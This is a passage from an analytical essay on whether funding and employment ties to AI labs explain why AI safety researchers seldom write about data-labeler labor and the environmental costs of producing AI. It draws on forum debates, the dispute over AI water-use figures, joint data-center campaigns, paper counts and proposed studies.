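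A second reply is that safety advocates are among the labs' harshest critics, so they can hardly be serving them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish. They also advised Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, against building ever larger systems. They describe executives as two-faced, citing Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence but left that threat out when he listed possible concerns for Congress in 2023.

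In March 2026, Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the race to build more powerful AI. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. People who want to stop a company's main business are unlikely to be keeping quiet about its contractors to protect its financial interests.

The reply is weaker against the idea that shared beliefs cause the silence. Someone convinced that AI will soon surpass humanity has little reason to think about data labelers, whether they found a lab or protest outside one. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, found the shared origins of the labs and the safety field odd. In a survey of 17 safety experts around 2024, he remarked that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

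A pause would reduce some of the harms of producing AI, since companies would have less reason to build data centers. But the protesters' demands were about superintelligence.

### Leaving the work to others

Safety researchers can also say that other people already study labor and the environment. Häggström describes a "division of labor" between AI safety and AI ethics, and his own career is an example. For more than a decade he aspired to work in both fields, but his research was on safety, and his work in AI ethics was mostly teaching and committee work. He says the safety researchers he talks to almost never object to what ethicists study, only to ethicists insisting that talk of extinction should stop.

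He also doubts that when one field gains support, the other loses it. He cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing the problems studied in AI ethics. This is evidence against the charge that AI safety distracts from those problems.

Leaving labor and environmental harms to other researchers works only if those researchers study them. Philosophers have written extensively about exploited workers and environmental harm, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that few papers at the main AI ethics conferences focus on either. Much of the evidence about pay and pollution has come from reporters, unions, regulators and workers, none of whom can easily see a lab's instructions to its raters or its contracts with data vendors. Safety researchers inside the labs sometimes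 can, so if they leave data work to outsiders, the people studying it will have less information.

### Masley and the water figures

Masley, whom WIRED (2025) identified as the head of an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., replied to the critics about one environmental cost of producing AI, its water use. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he checked the figures in Karen Hao's book. Hao had written that Google's proposed data center in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Masley noticed that this implied each resident used about 0.2 liters a day, less than a person needs to drink.

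The mistake came from a government document that gave cubic meters as liters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters. Hao (2025) took responsibility, thanked Masley and published a correction on December 17. Google's filing allowed for 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. The residents used about 5.10 billion liters in 2019. The correct ratio is

5.33 / 5.10 ≈ 1.05,

so at full permitted use the data center would take slightly more than everyone in the town.

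Masley thinks even this is misleading, because companies apply for enough water to cover the hottest days with every server running. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about 20 percent of its allowance. From this, Masley estimates that the Chilean site would have used about 22 percent as much water as the town, or 3 percent of the wider water system's supply, which serves some 650,000 people. Hao replies that scientists have not agreed on how much to discount the permitted amount, so choosing a figure would be speculation, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon asked for 48 percent more water for three data centers in Aragon, Spain, citing rising temperatures.

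Masley's figure is the better guess for water use in an ordinary year, while Hao's better describes what the town would have had to permit. Even the full permitted amount is only about a tenth of what the wider system supplied in 2019, but Chile was then in its tenth year of drought, so that share is not trivial.

Their other dispute was about AI's global water demand. Hao had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited were projecting withdrawals, which include water that power plants take from a river and put back. They expected about a tenth of that amount, 100 to 158 billion gallons, to evaporate. Masley calculates that about 3 percent of the original figure would be drinking water used in data centers. Hao changed "consume" to "use", and Masley praised her for dealing openly with the two main errors.

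This reply bears most directly on the critics' first premise, because if AI uses less water than they believe, silence about water needs less explaining. By July 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment podcast episode *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, Bateman and Masley (2026) were discussing Masley's wider case that data centers don't use especially large amounts of resources. But a modest share of a country's water or power use is weak evidence about how gas turbines affect a family living beside them, and it is irrelevant to trauma among data labelers.

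Masley's work also shows that someone close to the safety community can spend months on one of AI's environmental effects. A critic might answer that people with industry ties would readily correct exaggerated claims of harm but overlook understated ones. One check is whether they examine the companies' own figures just as critically. Masley prefers companies' measurements of the water their chatbots use to older outside estimates, which is reasonable if both cover the same things. Google's estimate for Gemini, for example, left out training.

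### The critics' own interests

In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Peter Königs directs the charge of bias at AI ethics itself. He argues that the way the field is organized pressures its members to portray AI critically, which makes their overall picture one-sided. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes some of these pressures. It says that an article is far more likely to be accepted if it criticizes AI, that grants go largely to people who can describe an ethical problem in need of research, and that chatbots have made professors' jobs harder. It also accuses the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities, of steering scholars toward social justice.

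Häggström offers a more speculative explanation. He suggests that many ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalized groups, and that a danger that would kill everyone doesn't fit this view. He does at least argue that the danger is real before he explains why others deny it. Dismissing the critics on the basis of their psychology alone would be the genetic fallacy.

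Critics who accept that interests can shape safety research should accept that they can shape AI ethics too. But one bias doesn't cancel another, because each can lead researchers to neglect different topics. A career incentive to find fault with AI should also have produced a great deal of research on data work and pollution, but surprisingly little has appeared at the AI ethics conferences. In any case, the best evidence on OpenAI's Kenyan contracts came from payslips and internal documents, which philosophers' career incentives could not have altered.

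### Safety advocates who agreed

Soon after Gebru's essay appeared in November 2022, someone copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum and proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement. The first commenter thought the database was a bad idea, partly because careful people would not be swayed by "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". The original poster compared the journalists to bullies who pick on the smallest children in a playground. Neither discussed Gebru's points about AI's harms.

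The only other commenter thought Gebru was wrong to say that financial interests had co-opted effective altruism, but wanted to know how much of her agenda the movement could carry out anyway. The commenter's list of problems to solve included the carbon footprint of AI hardware and software, which falls hardest on marginalized communities, and the "exploitation of labor to produce AI datasets". Gebru's essay mentions neither, so the commenter had gone beyond it to find the strongest form of her complaint. The comment, which received no replies, added that the best way to disprove her view of the movement would be to work on the harms she had raised.

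That proposal answers the critics better than defending anyone's motives would. If safety researchers with ties to the labs took up data work freely and published what they found, the claim that those ties keep them silent would be much less convincing. One unanswered comment is weak evidence about the community's attitude, but it shows that the idea was available to effective altruists by the end of 2022.

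Remmelt Ellen went further in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, posted in February 2024. Ellen argued that safety methods can't keep up with growing systems, that safety work is entangled with making AI more capable, that it helps companies sell products, and that its findings give other engineers ideas. None of these four objections is about the harm done in producing AI. Labor and pollution came up in the discussion, after another user defended safety jobs at labs by arguing that employees could blow the whistle on reckless behavior.

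Ellen answered that employees already had plenty to expose. They could pass on evidence of copied books and personal data, of underpaid data workers in poorer countries, of systems that companies had never tested for the uses they advertised, and of pollution from AI hardware. Ellen suggested looking for inside information about OpenAI's request for sexual images from Kenya. Ellen also advised employees to see a lawyer first and to photograph documents with a personal phone, because software might track a screenshot. Ellen warned them not to wait for a clear sign of extinction risk, because by then it would be too late.

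Remmelt Ellen's reason was partly tactical, since such disclosures would turn society against the companies. Ellen also regards present harms and extinction as stages of one process, and on this view helping data workers and preventing extinction are hardly separate causes. In another forum discussion, Ellen described "increasing harms here on a path to mass extinction" and urged the safety community to make the first move toward its critics, which would also improve the community's reputation.

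Others in the community were unconvinced. When a forum post proposed using employment law to protect underpaid workers and environmental law to restrict computing that pollutes, one reader objected that OpenAI and Meta generally pay their workers well, and that an AI running on geothermal power would be just as dangerous. The objection about pay seems to cover only the companies' own staff, not the people their contractors hire. The objection about geothermal power is sound if extinction is the only concern.

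*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* makes a more formal case for widening the field. Besides protection for workers whom AI might displace, it recommends collective licensing, under which developers would pay for the material they use to train models. This would address one production harm, the unpaid use of that material, but the money would go to writers and artists, not to the people who label data.

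### Joint campaigns

Opposition to data centers gave safety groups a chance to work with environmentalists and unions. In June 2026 more than 520 organizations sent Congress a letter asking it to halt the approval and construction of very large data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, organized the letter, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth signed it.

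A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combines safety concerns with labor and environmental ones. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, explains that construction would stop until safeguards ensured that AI did not threaten "the future of humanity", that workers shared in its gains, and that it did not raise electricity prices or destroy the environment. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices that February. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) endorsed the bill for the safety of "local communities and humanity", and a nurses' union also backed it. This support shows that politicians and unions have adopted some of the safety community's language, not that safety groups have adopted the unions' concerns.

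Another alliance formed in March 2026, when unions, faith groups, progressives and the conservative Steve Bannon issued a joint declaration on AI. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes: human control, concentrated power, the human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Only corporate accountability would obviously cover the treatment of contractors or people who live near AI facilities.

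Some safety advocates openly seek allies among people with other concerns about AI. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his main concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and that advocates should seek out people who worry about data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called jobs, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of the power of unaccountable billionaires. He argued that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies with larger constituencies. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that took on every issue would drop the issue of extinction once it started to bargain, and he doubts that data center moratoriums are good policy.

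An alliance with labor also means choosing between unions. *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (Jacobin, 2026) describes how construction workers want the jobs building data centers, while many white-collar workers oppose the projects. It suggests that the building trades could use their position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits.

People who live near a proposed data center benefit from a moratorium whatever its supporters' motives, but allies who joined to gain votes may leave once the alliance stops bringing them. Supporting a moratorium is weak evidence that safety advocates care about labor and environmental harms, because it would also slow AI development, which serves their goal of preventing extinction. Support for better pay and counseling for data labelers in Kenya would be stronger evidence, since those labelers can't vote in American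 elections and a raise for them would barely slow the labs. Transformer named content moderators in Nairobi among the people least represented in AI safety, and there is no known case of a safety group campaigning alongside a data workers' organization.

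## What comparisons between groups show

Comparing groups with different ties to AI labs tests the critics' fourth premise, that these ties cause the AI safety community's silence about the harm done in producing AI, more directly than mapping who pays whom. For example, Anthropic's safety staff and the people who protest outside its office can belong to the same community but have very different ties to the company. If jobs and money keep the community quiet, the protesters should say much more than the employees about data labelers, mines and power plants.

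### What each explanation predicts

The critics' explanation has two main alternatives. One is the priority argument, that a safety researcher does more good by working to prevent extinction. The other is habit. Most safety researchers trained in machine learning, and researchers in that field seldom interview workers or measure air pollution, regardless of who employs them.

In this table, "ties" means only employment and funding. Someone who shares the labs' belief that extinction matters most would behave just as the priority argument predicts, so comparing groups can't separate the shared-belief explanation from the priority argument.

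| Group | Attention to production harm if ties explain the silence | If reasoned priorities explain it | If research habits explain it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at labs | Very little | Very little | Little on labor, perhaps some on energy | No count. A few papers report raters' pay or list environmental harm |
| Safety groups hostile to labs (MIRI, PauseAI) | Much more than lab staff | As little as lab staff | No clear prediction, since many campaigners never trained in machine learning | Empty: no count. Their best-known statements are about extinction |
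| Academic safety researchers | More than lab staff | As little as lab staff | As little as lab staff | Empty: no count |
| Ethics researchers at companies | Less than independent ethics researchers | As much as independent ethics researchers | Little on labor, more on energy | No count. A few prominent studies of energy and emissions |
| Independent ethics researchers | More than any other group | More than any safety group | Little from computer scientists, more from social scientists | No separate count. About 2.2 percent of all ethics papers |

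No published study separately reports how often any of the five groups writes about production harm. A rate for lab safety staff would do little to distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict that these staff rarely write about it.

MIRI and PauseAI look like a better test, though still an imperfect one. With fewer ties to labs, they should say more about labor and environmental costs if ties explain the silence, but not if priorities do. However, people who join a group that wants to halt AI are probably more convinced than lab staff that it could kill everyone, so their silence could come from that belief even if ties keep other people silent. MIRI's independence is also uncertain, because it had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer asked.

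Academic safety researchers are a fairer comparison because their training and beliefs are closer to those of lab staff. In the closest evidence available, Strauss and colleagues found that 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with certain high-stakes subjects. That small gap is consistent with employment having a modest effect, but almost all of the subjects were harms from how AI systems behave rather than from how they are produced.

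### Labor and the environment in AI ethics

Ethics researchers generally don't put extinction first. If the priority argument were the main reason for the silence in AI safety, they should write about production harm far more often. The best available count comes from Silva and Oduro, who had a language model assign each conference paper one main topic. Of their 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labor and data work and 33 about environmental and societal impact, or 2.2 percent combined. Fairness and discrimination accounted for 42 percent, and privacy and surveillance for 23 percent.

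The 2.2 percent is only a rough measure of interest in production harm. It misses any paper on biased data that also discusses the people who labeled it. But "societal impact" is broader than the environment, so some of the 33 papers may be about something else. Another 190 papers were mainly about copyright, consent and the origins of data, topics that include the unpaid use of people's work. Counting all of them would raise the share to 6.6 percent.

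Safety papers have no comparable figure, because the list of safety topics included neither labor nor the environment. If safety researchers wrote about these subjects as often as ethics researchers do, about 47 of the 2,182 safety papers, or roughly 2 percent, would be mainly about them.

This is a problem for the strong version of the critics' claim, that most of the silence would end without the ties. Safety and ethics differ in training and priorities as well as in ties, and even without any of those differences, production harm would still be a minor subject in safety research. Critics can fairly reply that the ratio matters more than the total. If five safety papers actually cover labor and the environment, 47 would be more than nine times as many, and a few dozen good studies could change how companies treat their contractors.

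The low ethics figure fits a complaint Williams and colleagues made in 2022, that AI ethics had neglected labor. They asked researchers to consider their own use of crowdworkers to advance their careers while the workers' jobs remain insecure, and to set research agendas with workers. They did not blame the neglect on ethics researchers' ties to companies. Gebru, one of the three, put much more weight on funding when she wrote about AI safety that year.

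### Industry ties in AI ethics

Critics could answer that ethics researchers neglect labor and the environment because they depend on technology companies too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, and 33 of those had disclosed enough for their funding to be classified.

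Abdalla and Abdalla found that 19 of the 33 professors who wrote about ethics, or 58 percent, had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. The number rose to 32, or 97 percent, when they also counted funding during graduate study and any past job, including internships. Among all computer science professors with known funding, the shares were 52 and 84 percent. By these measures, the professors who wrote about ethics were no more independent of industry than their colleagues.

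These figures probably overstate how dependent the whole field of AI ethics is. One fairness paper was enough to put a professor in the ethics group, and the study left out sociologists, lawyers and philosophers in other departments. An old internship is a much weaker tie than a current salary. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that elite universities may be unusual and that they can't show that any company intended to influence research.

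FAccT, the field's main conference, has similar ties. Google sponsored it in all three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) focuses on the "silences" that close ties between industry and academia produce in the research record. Critics make much the same argument about AI safety. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in the FAccT community for *Four Years of FAccT*. One respondent said that some questions are "difficult to ask within industrial research", and another wanted more care in giving industry researchers key positions at the conference.

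AI ethics is therefore a poor stand-in for a field without ties. Its low rate of papers on production harm could mean that ties matter little, or that they discourage such papers in both fields. Equally strong ties couldn't explain why safety researchers write less about production harm than ethics researchers do, so critics who attribute that difference to ties have to show that safety's are stronger. They may well be, since many safety researchers work at frontier labs, but the professors' funding records can't show that.

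Working for an AI company does not always prevent someone from researching the harms of producing AI. Sasha Luccioni studied the environmental costs of AI while working at Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models. Its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. In 2022 she, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat estimated the emissions from training BLOOM, a language model that Hugging Face had helped to create. They attributed about 25 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to the electricity used for the training computation. The total was about 50 metric tons when they included idle equipment and the manufacture of the hardware.

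Hugging Face had less to fear from research on AI's emissions than Google did from the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The company promotes openness, and BLOOM's emissions were low for a model of its size because it was trained in France on mostly nuclear electricity. The contrast between Luccioni's experience and Gebru's suggests that a company's business model matters more than whether a researcher works in industry. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and neither woman worked in AI safety.

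### Research habits outside the labs

Some obstacles to studying data workers have little to do with frontier labs. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, where most respondents were academics, safety and ethics researchers rated how much different obstacles had kept them from doing research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, while effects on their careers averaged only 0.9. But the question was about research with people in general, and researchers might worry more about their careers if the research could embarrass a future employer.

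Their interviews help explain these ratings. One researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI that would have cost $300,000. Advisors or institutions discouraged several students from doing such work. One student said their advisor just wanted to improve benchmark scores and "achieve AGI". The student planned to slip the social questions they cared about into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

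Conferences may reinforce these habits. Two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so the low ethics figure may partly reflect what those conferences accept. The share of papers on race does vary by conference. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the 254 papers that focused on race, but only 2.5 percent of all the papers. Silva and Oduro did not report where the papers on labor and the environment appeared.

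Habit explains the silence about labor better than the silence about energy, because machine-learning researchers already have the skills to measure a model's electricity use and don't need interviews or an ethics board to do it. If habit were the whole explanation, safety researchers would write about energy more often than about data work. The count of ethics papers shows the opposite order, with 58 on labor and at most 33 on the environment, but it probably excluded papers that make models more efficient without discussing harm. Comparing the number of safety papers on each topic would be easy and could show where habit fails as an explanation.

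### A survey of 272 experts

If employment shapes which harms researchers take seriously, lab employees should rate environmental harm as less severe than other experts do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to offer a way to check this. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. One of the risks was environmental harm from developing and running AI, including harm from data centers' energy use and the materials in AI hardware.

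The published results do not break down these ratings by employer, and a breakdown would hardly help. Of the 227 experts who named their type of organization, 102 worked at universities and only 9 at frontier AI companies. Experts rated the severity of risks only in areas where they claimed expertise, and just 34 claimed it for environmental harm. If lab employees were as common among those 34 as among the 227, one or two of the 34 would work at a lab.

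The study is more relevant to the priority argument. The experts gave environmental harm a 12 percent chance of becoming catastrophic within five years, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. They gave the same estimate for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the devastation of a continent's environment. Taken at face value, these estimates contradict the idea that AI's environmental harms are too small to rank with the dangers that safety researchers study.

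But different people rated each risk. The 34 specialists in environmental harm may have been unusually worried about it, and the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities may have been unusually worried about those. Extinction, which carries great weight in the priority argument, is also far worse than the study's threshold for catastrophe. The ratings can't show whether data work deserves more attention, because it was not one of the 24 risks.

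### Did the priorities come before the labs?

Frontier labs did not create the belief that advanced AI is the most important problem. Yudkowsky co-founded the organization that became MIRI ten years before DeepMind existed, in 2000, and Katja Grace has described the people who were already worried about AI in 2009.

Producing AI was already causing some harm at that time. Williams and colleagues describe how the image collection ImageNet appeared in 2009 with labels from workers on Mechanical Turk, some of whom earned only a few cents per task. The few people then concerned with AI safety did not write about these workers, even though no frontier lab was paying them to keep quiet. But they had little reason to notice the problem, since they mostly wrote theory and did not hire labelers. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about researchers who later built their methods on human ratings.

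The field has also changed too much for its origins to explain it today. In Silva and Oduro's count, 85 percent of the safety papers are from 2024 and 2025. Many of the people who wrote them probably entered the field after labs had begun hiring and lab investors had begun funding research. Although labs did not invent the field's priorities, they could have sustained them by hiring people who held them and giving newcomers a reason to adopt them.

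Another difficulty for the critics is that some people founded, funded or joined labs because they already believed AI was extremely dangerous. The same belief could lead them to ignore data work. Researchers with ties would then write less about production harm even if the ties had no effect.

### Would a lab fear a wage scandal more than a halt?

If safety researchers were simply protecting the labs' finances, they would be more willing to call for a raise for data workers than for a halt to AI development. OpenAI's three contracts for labeling in Kenya were worth about $200,000 in total, so paying five times as much would have cost it another $800,000. A raise for all of a lab's data workers today would cost far more, but a halt could threaten most of the value of a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. Yet more than 1,000 employees of AI companies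 signed a petition about pacing frontier AI development, and no comparable petition for data workers is known.

Critics can reply that talk of catastrophe advertises the product. An investor who hears that a system might take over the world also hears that it is extraordinarily powerful, while a story about underpaid labelers makes it look cheap and exploitative. A halt may also seem so unlikely that calling for one costs the company almost nothing. With invented numbers, if one employee's public statement raises the chance of a halt by one in a million, the expected loss to a company worth $380 billion is

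$380,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = $380,000.

If the same employee leaked a payslip, the leak might cost the company $5 million in raises and legal fees. The company would then have more reason to fear the payslip, even though a halt would cost far more.

The reply is strongest for executives who warn about AI's power while continuing to build it. It is weaker for people who demand binding limits, because a company can advertise its product's power without anyone trying to ban the product. It also doesn't explain why an independent researcher would want to protect a lab's image.

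Williams and colleagues give an example of a company reacting strongly to solidarity with low-paid workers. In 2019 more than 8,700 Amazon employees signed a letter demanding action on climate change, and some later organized a walkout. The day before the walkout, Amazon pledged to reach net-zero carbon by 2040. Two of the organizers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, say the company disciplined them and threatened to fire them after the walkout. It fired them in 2020, hours after their group invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe conditions during the pandemic. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

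The case supports the idea that a technology company may fear an alliance between its well-paid and badly paid workers more than criticism of its emissions. But Amazon's retail business depends on a very large warehouse workforce, which could stop deliveries by striking. Data labelers employed by contractors in other countries have much less power over a lab. Amazon may also have been looking for a reason to fire the two women since the climate protest.

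### A study that could decide the question

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their coding of safety papers, including any they classed under the abuse of crowdworkers and data labor. Researchers could start by sorting these papers by their authors' employers and comparing how often each group addressed labor or the environment.

The main problem would be sample size, because the rates are probably so low. Suppose that 1 percent of papers by lab employees and 2 percent of papers by university researchers mention production harm. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a risk of no more than 5 percent of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of papers they would need in each group is approximately

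(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of success. The next part measures how much the two rates would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the rates. Each group would need more papers than the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's entire collection. If half of those papers came from labs and half from universities, and one group's rate were 1 percent, the study could reliably detect a difference only if the other group's rate were about 2.6 percent or more.

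Detecting a larger difference, such as 1 percent versus 5 percent, would take only about 280 papers per group, so existing collections could test the strong version of the critics' claim. The weak version would require many more texts. Searching whole papers instead of abstracts, and adding preprints and forum posts, would help by finding more mentions. Researchers should count passing mentions separately from investigations, since a sentence about raters' pay is a much weaker sign of interest than a study of it.

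Even a large difference between labs and universities could come from who chooses to work at a lab. A better study would follow the same researchers before and after they joined a lab and compare them with similar researchers who stayed at universities over the same years. In an invented example, the share of papers mentioning harm from producing AI falls from 3 to 1 percent among those who join labs and from 3 to 2.5 percent among those who stay. The estimated effect of joining is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

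A study could also check whether researchers write more about the harms of producing AI after they leave labs, which should happen only if publication review or fear had kept them quiet. Few researchers write about these harms, so the study would need to cover many job changes, and it could still mislead if people's beliefs changed shortly before they took new jobs.

An experiment could test more directly whether financial ties and reasoned priorities affect which projects safety researchers propose. Researchers could invite several hundred safety researchers to propose a project on data work, choosing at random whether each invitation came from a funder that owns shares in a lab or from one that doesn't. If financial ties inhibit people, the independent funder should receive more proposals. Half of each group could also receive evidence that such projects are cheap, neglected and likely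 to improve workers' lives. People who choose topics by reasoned priorities should be more likely to submit a proposal if they receive that evidence, whoever sent the invitation.

None of these studies would show what happens inside a lab when someone proposes an unwelcome project. Abdalla and Abdalla note that the tobacco industry's motives for funding research stayed hidden until litigation exposed its internal documents in 1998. Rejected proposals and reviewers' comments on draft papers could be just as informative about frontier labs.
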